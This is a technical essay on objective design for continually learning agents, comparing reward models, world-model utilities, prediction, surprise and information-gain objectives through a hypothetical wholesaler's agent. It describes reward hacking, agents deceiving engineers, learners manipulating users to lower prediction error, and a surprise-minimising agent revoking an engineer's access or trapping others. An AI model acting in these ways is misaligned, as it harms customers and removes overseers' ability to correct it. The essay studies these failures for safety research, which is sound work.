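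Another commenter found Byrnes's examples unrealistic, since human feedback would correct an agent long before it could force anyone to exercise. The commenter thought a more likely failure was a value function that had learned some strange proxy for reward. Byrnes replied that capable agents explore too widely for early lessons to hold them back. For example, a chess program that has learned that losing its queen is bad can still discover a queen sacrifice.

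Some replies relied on containment. If people restricted what an agent could do and reset its memory often, they could get useful research out of it even if its motives were bad. Frequent resets suit a system that starts each job afresh, but they would erase what a continual learner had learned since the last reset.

Another commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might say alignment is a normal engineering problem that researchers will have time to work on before agents can do irreparable damage. Byrnes thinks this does not settle whether a practical solution exists, although he guesses that one does.

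In December 2025 Byrnes published a post titled *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. In his replies, he distinguishes a reward for pressing a button, which depends only on outward events, from human social rewards, which seem to depend also on what a person is thinking. Many people, for example, take little pleasure in praise they know they don't deserve. Such a field might study how to make an agent's reward depend on its plans in a similar way, so that the agent might get no reward for winning praise by deceit. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how this part of the brain works. The title of his February 2026 post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), suggests he has not become more hopeful.

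Much of his objection applies to agents of modest ability. Composer's invalid calls were reward hacking, and so was the behaviour of a boat in the racing game *Coast Runners* that spun in circles to collect points. A modest agent can also misjudge an unfamiliar plan, and the damage depends largely on its permissions, since any agent with permission to delete the order table can do so by mistake. Only outwitting the engineers requires very good planning. But the wholesaler's agent has no engineers watching it, so it lacks trial-and-error correction from the start and could hack its reward from February to December without deceiving anyone.

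### A frozen model of human judgement

A designer who distrusts instruments can collect human judgements before release and train a reward model to imitate them. In a common method, raters compare pairs of replies, and training gives each reply $y$ a score $R(y)$ such that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1) - R(y_2))}}.$$

If the reward model scores one reply 2 points higher than another, that reply should win about 88% of the raters' comparisons. The engineers then freeze the reward model, and the agent learns from the model's scores without further human ratings.

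Those scores reflect what certain people thought of certain replies at a certain time. When the wholesaler shortens its returns period in July, a reward model frozen in January may still favour replies that promise the old period. The agent's replies can therefore become wrong even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

The scores can also go wrong even if the world stays the same, when the agent starts to write replies unlike any that the raters saw. Suppose the raters saw replies containing up to four facts about an order and always preferred the one with more facts, so the model learned to give one point per fact. Customers do benefit by one point per fact up to four, but each further fact takes away one point because a long reply makes the delivery date harder to find. The model correctly scores replies like those in its training data, but it gives 12 points to a reply with twelve facts, which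 is worth −4 to the customer.

Engineers often limit this by penalising the agent for departing from its original policy $\pi_0$. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy then has $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Suppose the original policy writes a particular four-fact reply with probability 0.1 and a particular twelve-fact reply with probability one in a million. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the long reply against the short one by $e^8$, or about 2,981. The long reply is still only 3% as likely as the short one.

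In continual learning, engineers must decide which policy counts as the original. If they measure each round's departure from the previous round's policy, the second round multiplies the odds of the long reply by 2,981 again, making it 89 times as likely as the short one. The penalty then limits only how fast the agent drifts. Measuring every round against the policy from January would limit the total drift, but would also penalise useful changes.

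As Byrnes tentatively understands it, when engineers remove the penalty and optimise hard against a reward model, the language model may print the same word over and over and receive a high score. Anyone reading the output would notice that, but the twelve-fact replies would be harder to spot because each is accurate and looks diligent. Scores would rise while replies grew longer and more alike, and people comparing new replies would begin to disagree with the frozen model's scores. Even without new comparisons, any score above 4 in this example is a warning, because no reply the raters saw had scored that high.

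### Utility defined over the world model

Instruments and frozen judgements both score what reaches the agent, which may differ from what happened. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes scoring the agent's model of the world instead. He wanted to prevent agents from fooling themselves by altering their own observations, for example with the delusion boxes that other theorists had described. The agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$, taking into account how plausible each model was beforehand. It then computes utility over the hidden states $z$ that the model says the world may have passed through:

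$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent can observe a switch that takes a random position every four steps, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position. The agent can also override its sensor and feed itself any reading. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it overrides the sensor, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. But an agent rewarded for matching the sensor's reading could choose the reading itself and score 1 every time.

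The wholesaler could use the same idea by rewarding the agent for deliveries that its world model infers from warehouse stock, couriers' messages and customers' complaints. The agent would gain nothing by marking undelivered orders as delivered, provided its model correctly attributed those entries to the agent. Hibbard demonstrates the method with two small examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general. He also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would have no reason to keep observing it.

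With this method, the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, which is a particular problem for continual learning. The function therefore starts as a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent must match to something in the model. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent may find no match, in which case it fails or keeps looking, and that a match may change as the agent goes on learning. He proves, under assumptions that include an agent program closed to outside interference, that the agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function. But the proof covers only the wording of the goal, not what the words refer to.

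Suppose the specification is "keep as many customers as possible". In August, the closest match to "customer" in the model is a shop that places orders, and there are 1,000 such shops. After the company buys its competitor in September, the model predicts orders better by grouping shops under the firm that pays for their orders, so "customer" now matches 300 paying firms. One of those firms has 50 shops. Losing 49 of them would have lowered the agent's score by 49 points in August, but in October it doesn't change the score as long as the last shop stays.

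An observer would see the agent's customer count fall from 1,000 to 300 on a day when no customer left, and small shops would start to get worse service. Anyone who had kept the August model could score the same week with both versions and get different scores. The designer could prevent the change by freezing the part of the model that identifies customers, but then the agent might not recognise the competitor's customers at all.

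## Prediction as the objective

Instruments, human raters and written utility functions can all go out of date, and the wholesaler's agent has nobody to tell it when they do. Forecasts are easier to check, because the next observation shows how good each one was. But three different proposals go by the name of prediction, and an agent would behave quite differently under each. All three use the agent's surprise at its next observation,

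$$S_t = -\log_2 p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $a_t$ the action, $o_{t+1}$ the next observation and $\theta$ the weights of the world model.

- Passive prediction, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[S_t]$: the agent adjusts only its world model, and something else chooses its actions.
- Surprise minimisation, $\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t S_t]$: the agent also chooses its actions so as to be surprised less.
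- Surprise seeking, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t S_t]$: the agent chooses its actions so as to be surprised more, while its world model goes on learning to predict.

If someone pulled each lever on the three-lever machine a hundred times, a model trained by passive prediction would put the chance of heads near 0.9 (or 0.1) for lever A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. These estimates give no reason to pull one lever over another.

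For the other two agents, expected surprise starts at 1 bit for A, 1 bit for B and 0 for C. The surprise-minimiser always pulls C. The surprise-seeker is indifferent between A and B at first. If it tries A and sees a head, the probability that A favours heads rises to 0.9, so the chance of another head is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ and A's expected surprise falls to 0.68 bits. A tail would reduce it by the same amount. B is a fair coin and always offers 1 bit, so the surprise-seeker pulls B from then on. Neither agent properly learns whether A favours heads or tails.

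### A target at every step

Before the engineer renames the tables in April, the wholesaler's world model might assign a probability of 0.02 to an error when the agent queries the order table. The first failed query then has a surprise of 5.6 bits. Training with the returned error as the label raises the probability, and once it reaches 0.9, another failure has a surprise of only 0.15 bits.

The objective also penalizes exaggerated forecasts, because if a forecast does not affect the outcome, its average surprise is lowest when it matches the true probability. For example, if 70% of customers reorder within a month, a forecast of 0.7 has an average surprise of 0.88 bits, while a forecast of 0.9 averages 1.10 bits.

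A world model predicts outcomes but doesn't rate them, so a person, a rule or a planner with a goal still has to choose the agent's actions. Those actions also determine what the model learns next. If the agent never offers partial refunds, its forecast of how customers would respond to one can stay wrong all year without increasing its measured prediction error.

### A predictor without goals

A prediction objective doesn't specify what an agent should do, and Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues regard this as an advantage. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a system called Scientist AI. They argue that an agent must have intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world to be dangerous, so a very intelligent system could still be safe if it had no goals and could only answer questions. One part of Scientist AI would propose causal theories to explain the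 data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. At the optimum of training, each question has one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for the effects it would have.

A classifier trained in the ordinary way to give high probability to the right answers is not goal-directed, in their sense of the term, but it does have a preference if its training counts mistakes about one class double. Predicting human text carries a different risk, because the model may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation.

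In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by rewriting the training data. A customer's message, "my parcel never came", would become a record that this customer wrote those words on a certain date. That the parcel never came is a separate statement, and the predictor has to infer its probability. Someone can then ask whether the parcel came and get an estimate rather than an imitation of what a customer would say.

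Their second requirement is consequence-invariant training. The predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions may not depend on what happens after release. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours it for causing one effect rather than another.

They support this with a bound. Suppose we sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply such a fraction. Then

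$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C\,R.$$

If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training contains no signal that rewards such errors. The bound covers only danger that arises within the predictor, not ordinary mistakes or misuse. The method for rewriting the data is so far a list of requirements with no finished algorithm.

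The wholesaler also needs a system that acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a predictor would become an agent if software repeatedly queried it for what an agent would do to reach a goal, and then did it. Bengio and colleagues would put the goal in explicit code that people can audit, and use the predictor to estimate the harm from each proposed action and block the risky ones. *AI Safety* (2026) adds that such a predictor should work alongside independent verification and operational controls. Scientist AI is a plan for checking actions, and it doesn't specify what goal an agent without a supervisor should pursue.

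It also fits continual learning awkwardly, because observations made after release may be used only in the next training run, as part of a larger dataset. The wholesaler could perhaps retrain its predictor every month under this rule, but an agent that updated itself after each conversation would break it.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose the agent tells customers how likely a popular part is to sell out this week. If it announces 0.1, they order as usual and the part sells out 10% of the time. If it announces 0.5, enough of them stock up early that the part sells out 50% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated, meaning the event happens as often as forecast. But a calibrated forecast of $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the first announcement and 0.25 for the second. A learner that minimizes this error and accounts for its influence on customers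 will therefore announce 0.1 rather than 0.5.

Customers would also prefer that world, but only by coincidence. If announcing a probability of 0.99 made a shortage 99% likely, the expected error would be 0.0099, and the learner would minimize its error by causing a shortage nearly every week.

Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two standards for a model whose use changes its data. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that result from using model $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be its loss on an example $z$. A stable model $\theta_S$ and an optimal model $\theta_O$ satisfy

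$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate model is evaluated on the data that would result from using that candidate.

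A stable forecast can still be a poor one. In the shortage example, 0.1 and 0.5 are both stable, although 0.5 has the largest expected error that a calibrated forecast can have. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that search for stable models converge on the worst model by the standard of optimality. The wholesaler could retrain every week, get calibrated forecasts, and never find out that a different announcement would have left more parts on the shelf. Optimality avoids this problem, but it gives the learner a reason to steer its customers. A good forecasting record also doesn't show that the forecaster had no influence on the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that actively shape the data while making forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

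*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which engineers optimise a model, release it, and find that its release has changed the data. An agent that keeps learning after release repeats this cycle continually.

### Whether learners exploit their influence

A learner's opportunity to lower its error by changing the world matters only if the learner takes it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learners take such opportunities. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in the data that the algorithm causes. They call an incentive to cause this shift hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

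In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error at the current step. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's entire variance from the error at the next step. A learner trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the prediction to reduce the current error, kept predicting close to zero.

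The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict. The loss function was the same, but learners that happened to make their own future easier to predict scored better at selection, so they were copied more often.

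Making a learner short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent this. In a second test, cooperating lowered an agent's present reward by 0.5 and raised its next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to value only the present reward, so it should never have cooperated. Yet with Q-learning, a common algorithm, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five, even without a population. The agent usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the reward for having cooperated one step earlier. Q-learning credited that reward to the current action instead of the earlier one.

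Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The simulation shows that a different training method can enlarge these shifts even when the stated objective stays the same. It can't show how often real services cause such shifts, because they were built into the simulation.

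The wholesaler's agent could also lower its prediction error by driving away customers who are hard to predict. Suppose 90% of customers ask ordinary questions, on which the agent's average error is 0.1, and the rest ask unusual ones, on which it is 0.5. The overall error is 0.14. If the agent's replies drive the second group away, the error falls to 0.10, although the agent has not become better at predicting anyone. A company that tested two versions on live customers and kept the one with the lower error would be selecting for replies that drive these customers away.

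Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that another learner got the benefit of each manipulation. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation. The method also requires multiple copies of the environment, and the wholesaler has only one set of customers.

Bengio and colleagues forbid the selection itself. Their rules exclude choosing between saved versions by the error measured after release. For forecasts that affect their own outcomes, they require the announced value $q$ to remain the predictor's estimate once it takes the announcement into account:

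$$q = Q\left(y \mid x, \text{announcing } q\right),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor, $y$ the event and $x$ the context. Both 0.1 and 0.5 meet this condition in the shortage example, and the surrounding code then chooses between them by an explicit rule. Sometimes no value meets it. If a warning makes the warehouse restock, the chance of a shortage might be 0.8 after any announcement below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other. The code then has to settle for something close, such as 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3. Either way, a person has to write the rule, because prediction alone gives no acceptable reason to favour fewer shortages.

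### Acting to avoid surprise

Surprise minimisation makes influence over the world the whole point of the objective. The idea owes much to the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, describes it as a general theory of how systems that keep themselves separate from their environment must behave. According to the theory, we can see such systems as minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

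$$F = -\log p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid o)\right).$$

The first term is the surprise of an observation $o$. The second measures how far the system's belief $q(z)$ about the hidden causes $z$ lies from the correct belief given that observation. It is never negative, so free energy is always at least as large as surprise. A system can lower $F$ by improving its beliefs or by acting to get observations it expects. For example, a person who feels colder than expected can put on a coat. (Planning under the theory uses a related quantity, expected free energy, which also gives credit for gathering information.)

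Critics objected that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In 2012 Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Evolution has made animals strongly expect to be fed, warm and active, so starving in a dark room is very surprising to them.

If an animal assigns a probability $p$ of 0.9 to being fed on any day and 0.1 to being hungry, a fed day has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a hungry day 3.3 bits, so the animal will leave the room to eat. But an agent that minimises surprise behaves exactly like one that maximises a reward of $\log p$, which is higher for being fed. Animals got this reward through evolution, whereas the designer of an artificial agent has to choose it. The reply therefore defends the theory by bringing back a decision that surprise minimisation seemed to make unnecessary.

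Continual learning can also undo an agent's goals when they are encoded as expectations. Suppose the animal's 0.9 expectation of being fed carries the weight of ten days' experience, nine fed and one hungry. After 90 hungry days in the dark room, the animal would put the chance of hunger at 91 in 100, and a meal would surprise it. The expectations that stand in for goals therefore have to stay fixed while the agent learns everything else.

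### Surprise minimisation in games

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tried the objective without giving the agent any expectation of food or success. Their agent estimates how common each state has been so far in the current episode, and its reward for reaching state $s_t$ is

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

SMiRL rewards an agent for being in familiar states, using an estimate of how probable each state is. The agent updates the estimate after every step, and its policy takes the estimate as input, so the agent can learn that an unfamiliar place will become familiar if it stays. For instance, a robot that builds a shelter sees new things at first but is then protected from the changing weather. The estimated probability of a state doesn't depend on the previous state, so even regular change counts as surprising. A lamp that alternates between red and green gives the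 agent 1 bit of surprise at each step, even though the next color is easy to predict.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. In *Tetris*, falling blocks pile up in changing patterns unless the player clears rows. If a square on the board has been empty 95% of the time, the surprise is 0.07 bits when it is empty and 4.3 bits when it is filled, so the agent has a reason to keep the board clear. Without task rewards, agents learned to play *Tetris*, avoid damage in the shooting game *Doom*, keep a simulated humanoid from falling and escape pursuers in a maze.

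Berseth and colleagues make clear that these results depend on the choice of environments. Where nothing happens unless the agent acts, it may minimise surprise by doing nothing. The games are also designed so that disorder accompanies failure, whereas the wholesaler wants some kinds of disorder, such as a new customer with an odd request. An agent that minimised surprise well might send everyone the same reply and discourage all but the most routine orders.

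The agent in those games could also see most of what mattered. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reintroduced the dark room in one of its environments, as an empty room next to a busy one with moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around it and can stop a particle by tagging it. An agent that minimised the surprise of its observations, as SMiRL does, often hid in the empty room.

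Rhinehart and colleagues trace this to a gap in Friston's theory. The theory includes a proof that keeping observations orderly also keeps the hidden state of the world orderly, but the proof assumes a one-to-one correspondence between the two, which doesn't exist for an agent that can't see through walls. Their agent therefore keeps a belief $q_t(z)$ about the hidden state at each step, averages all its beliefs so far into $\bar q(z)$, and tries to keep the entropy of that average low.

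In a simplified version, one particle jumps at random to one of sixteen squares at each step, and an agent in the busy room can see all sixteen.

| What the agent does | Entropy of what it sees | Entropy of its belief at each step | Entropy of its average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 0 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Watches the particle | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Stops the particle | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

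To lower the entropy of its average belief, the agent has to find the particle and stop it. It could just hide from the particle if the objective measured only its observations, or just watch the particle if the objective measured only its present beliefs.

The reward that Rhinehart and colleagues mainly used is slightly different:

$$r_t = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_t(z) \,\|\, \bar q(z)\right).$$

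The objective penalises a belief for differing from the average but also favours broad beliefs, to encourage exploration. In theory, this brings back the dark room problem, because an agent that stayed equally uncertain about all sixteen squares would score 0, the maximum, just like one that had stopped the particle.

In experiments, however, agents with this reward did take control. Rhinehart and colleagues tested three environments, with 150 trials per method after five million training steps. These agents stopped the particles, shot approaching monsters in *Doom* and captured a bouncing box, all without task rewards. Agents rewarded instead for gaining information about the hidden state mostly found the moving objects and watched them.

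The success of these agents also raises a safety concern. Rhinehart and colleagues note that several such robots might learn to trap or disable one another, because each makes the world less predictable for the rest. They also note that without safeguards, such an agent might trap or destroy living things. The wholesaler's agent could do something similar but milder with ordinary permissions. An engineer who renames tables makes the agent's world less predictable, so it would have a reason to revoke her access.

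An agent that minimises surprise also needs a world model that includes the things it could control. If the model leaves out the moving particles in the environment, the agent can minimise surprise by standing still instead of stopping them. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a second, curiosity-driven policy to collect data where the world model was weak.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

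Surprise seeking became a popular source of curiosity after Deepak Pathak and colleagues published *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They rewarded an agent for the error in its forecast of the next observation:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_{t+1})\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi$ turns an image into a short list of numbers, $\hat\phi$ is the forecast of that list, and $\eta$ sets the scale. If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, surprise rises with squared error. As the world model learns a place, the error there falls and the agent moves on. With no reward from the game, the agent completed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

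In 2018 Yuri Burda, Pathak and colleagues ran the same kind of agent in 54 environments without extrinsic reward, most of them Atari games. The agent often scored well even though it was never shown the score. One reason is that dying sends it back to the start of the game, where it earns little reward because it already knows that part well. Designers also tend to build games so that players see new things as they progress. Berseth and colleagues similarly argue that interesting events in video games happen mainly when the player does something specific and coherent. They argue that in a world full of events outside its control, an agent that seeks novelty can find it by watching things change around it.

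The standard example of how rewarding an agent for prediction error can fail is a television that shows random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching. A lever whose result depends on a coin flip has the same effect. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, the agent learned to reach the goal far more slowly than it did without the television.

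The wholesaler's customers would probably be the equivalent of the television. They usually respond to a correct answer with a short thank-you, which the agent can predict, but a bizarre answer might get anger, confusion, jokes or silence, depending on the customer. An agent that was good at seeking surprise would therefore learn to give bizarre answers, and its world model could keep improving all year while it did so.

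Researchers have since found several partial remedies. Pathak and colleagues had already trained the encoder $\phi$ to keep only what helps identify the agent's own action, so that it would ignore things like leaves moving in the background. This fails once the agent holds a television's remote control, because its actions then affect what appears on the screen.

Random network distillation, another method from 2018, has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly chosen network for the observation it has just received. The observation fully determines this output, so the prediction error falls as similar observations recur. On the lever machine, heads and tails would both become familiar after a few pulls, and B would stop attracting the agent. A would also stop attracting it, possibly before the agent had learned how someone had set it. A screen that kept showing new pictures could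 still hold the agent's attention.

Measuring disagreement between several world models works better here. If one model puts the chance of heads on lever A at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.1, the variance of their forecasts is 0.16. If both put lever B at 0.5, the variance is zero. An agent rewarded for disagreement pulls A only until the models agree. With little data, the models may also disagree about B, a fair coin, but their forecasts converge as the agent pulls it more. The curious partner that Rhinehart and colleagues trained used seven models in this way to approximate information gain with little compute.

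## Information gain and learning progress as the objective

An agent that seeks disagreement between its models is roughly pursuing expected information gain, the amount by which it expects its next observation to change its beliefs. Under this objective, a surprising observation is valuable only if the agent can learn from it, so the agent soon leaves lever B alone.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose the agent considers several models $m$ of its world and gives each a probability $b(m)$. If model $m$ gives observation $o$ the probability $p(o \mid m)$, the agent's overall forecast is $p(o) = \sum_m b(m)\,p(o \mid m)$. After seeing $o$, the agent uses Bayes' rule to change its belief in each model to $b(m \mid o) = b(m)\,p(o \mid m)/p(o)$. The information gain is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

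$$\mathrm{IG}(o) = \sum_m b(m \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{b(m \mid o)}{b(m)}.$$

The agent has to choose its action before it knows $o$, so it averages over its own forecast. By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the formula equals $p(o \mid m)/p(o)$, and the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_m b(m) \sum_o p(o \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid m)}{p(o)} = H(o) - \sum_m b(m)\,H(o \mid m).$$

The expected information gain is the entropy of the next observation minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which model was true. For pure noise the two entropies are equal, so the expected gain is zero.

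| Next pull | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy if the agent knew the truth | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever A, first pull | 1.000 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Lever A, after one head | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Lever A, after two heads | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.030 |
| Lever B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Lever C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The information-seeker keeps pulling A until it is nearly sure how the lever was set, whereas the surprise-seeker moves to B after one pull.

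Researchers score single observations in two ways. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2020) uses the divergence above, also known as Bayesian surprise. The two scores have the same expected value but can differ widely for a single observation. If A gives a head and then a tail, the tail moves the agent's belief that A favours heads from 0.9 back to 0.5. The divergence is 0.74 bits, but the entropy of the beliefs rises by 0.53 bits, so the divergence score rewards the agent for learning that its first impression was weak, while the entropy score penalises it.

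### Why the drive fades in a fixed world

The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about lever A, so all its pulls of A can yield at most 1 bit on average. Once that uncertainty is gone, no lever is better than another. In any fixed world, the total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's starting beliefs. If that entropy is finite, the average gain per step over an infinite lifetime is zero whatever the agent does. The designer therefore cannot use long-run average gain to distinguish a diligent learner from an idle one, and has to use a finite horizon or discount later gains.

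In a changing world, the agent always has more to learn. Suppose A's bias flips with probability 0.05 between pulls. After a head, the chance that A favours heads is 0.86 instead of 0.9, because the bias may have flipped since. The second pull is then worth 0.276 bits instead of 0.211. Even if someone told the agent the exact setting, the next pull would be worth 0.115 bits, and waiting ten steps before pulling would raise that to 0.474. The agent therefore keeps returning to A for as long as it runs. Similarly, the wholesaler's agent would have a reason to look up the returns policy again in July, even if it had known the policy in January.

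The designer also has to decide which information to reward. If A's bias flipped with probability 0.5 before every pull, its outcomes would be indistinguishable from those of a fair coin. Each pull would still give the agent 0.531 bits of information about the bias during that pull, but knowing that bias would not help it predict the next pull's outcome. The designer could avoid rewarding such short-lived knowledge by counting only information that improves later forecasts.

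### Agents that seek only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau proposed agents that pursue knowledge instead of reward. Such an agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each environment $\nu$ an initial weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so simpler environments start out more probable.

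The entropy-seeking version maximises only the first term of the formula, so it chooses the actions whose results it finds hardest to predict. This is enough in a deterministic world, where the second term is zero because anyone who knew the true program could predict everything. For noisy worlds, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed an information-seeking version in 2013 that uses both terms.

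Leike and Hutter (2015) summarise the proven results about the two agents in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. In any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, each agent's performance approaches the best possible by its own standard. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, whereas a reward-seeking Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn only the value of what it does.

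The guarantees are asymptotic and don't bound how long learning takes. The agent's beliefs also need not settle on a single model. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can refute.

Aslanides built browser software that runs small versions of these agents. In one demonstration, each agent started in a maze beside a square that showed random symbols from a large set. The entropy-seeking agent stayed to watch the symbols, while the information-seeking agent ignored them and explored. A second experiment left out the noisy square and ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps in a ten-by-ten maze with one dispenser, which gave a reward 75% of the time.

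| Average share of reachable squares visited | Separate beliefs about each square | Beliefs only about where the dispenser is |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking agent | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Entropy-seeking agent | 72.7% | 65.9% |

In the right-hand column, the information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn once it found the dispenser. Every action was then worth zero, so it wandered at random. How much it explored depended largely on whether it happened to find the dispenser early, and results varied widely from run to run.

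The entropy-seeking agent can fail even without noise if its probabilities don't sum to one, as happens when an environment may stop. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action produces a symbol with probability 0.1, and the symbol reveals which of two environments is real. Another action produces the same symbol in both environments with probability 0.5. The entropy formula gives the first action 0.432 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent picks the second, which teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one fixes this.

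No computer can run either agent exactly as defined. Leike and Hutter proved that, for a finite lifetime, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal policy. However, there is no general way to tell when the guesses have settled. For an exactly optimal policy, they proved only that such a program would exist if it also had an oracle that determines whether any given program ever halts. They do not expect anyone to improve on this.

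They also found a version of Lattimore's agent BayesExp that a program can approximate in the same way. BayesExp seeks information when it expects to gain more than a threshold, and seeks reward otherwise. The threshold falls towards zero over time. With suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best possible reward also goes to zero, even in noisy environments.

Small versions also take a lot of computation, because while planning, the agent has to simulate how each possible observation would change its beliefs. In Aslanides's software, the worst-case planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, so planning with 100 hypotheses can take 100 times as long as with ten.

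### Cheaper measures of learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress compares the number of bits the agent needs to store its history $h$ before and after it improves its model:

$$r = C(\text{old model}, h) - C(\text{new model}, h).$$

Suppose ten pulls of A give nine heads. Storing these results takes 10 bits with a model that gives heads a probability of 50%, and 4.7 bits with one that gives heads 90%, so switching from the first model to the second is 5.3 bits of progress. Ten pulls of B take 10 bits both before and after learning, so there is no progress. To measure progress, the agent has to keep its history and run both the old and new models over it, which takes longer as the history grows unless the agent checks only a sample.

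VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, applies the divergence formula to a neural network. Instead of a single number for each weight, the network stores a bell curve that represents its uncertainty. The agent trains on what it has just seen, and the divergence of the new curves from the old ones is added to its extrinsic reward. If a curve's variance $\sigma^2$ stays fixed while its centre moves from $w$ to $w'$, the divergence is

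$$\frac{(w - w')^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

in units of about 1.44 bits. This needs twice as many stored numbers as an ordinary network, as well as an extra update to score each observation. It also ignores any connections between the agent's beliefs about different weights.

Measuring information gain by disagreement within an ensemble means using a handful of trained models in place of the full range of possible ones. If the ensemble has one model for each of lever A's two settings, weighted equally, the formula gives the full 0.531 bits for the first pull. Many methods instead use the variance of the models' forecasts, which is easier to compute. The agent has to train every model in the ensemble, and models that learn from the same data may make the same mistakes.

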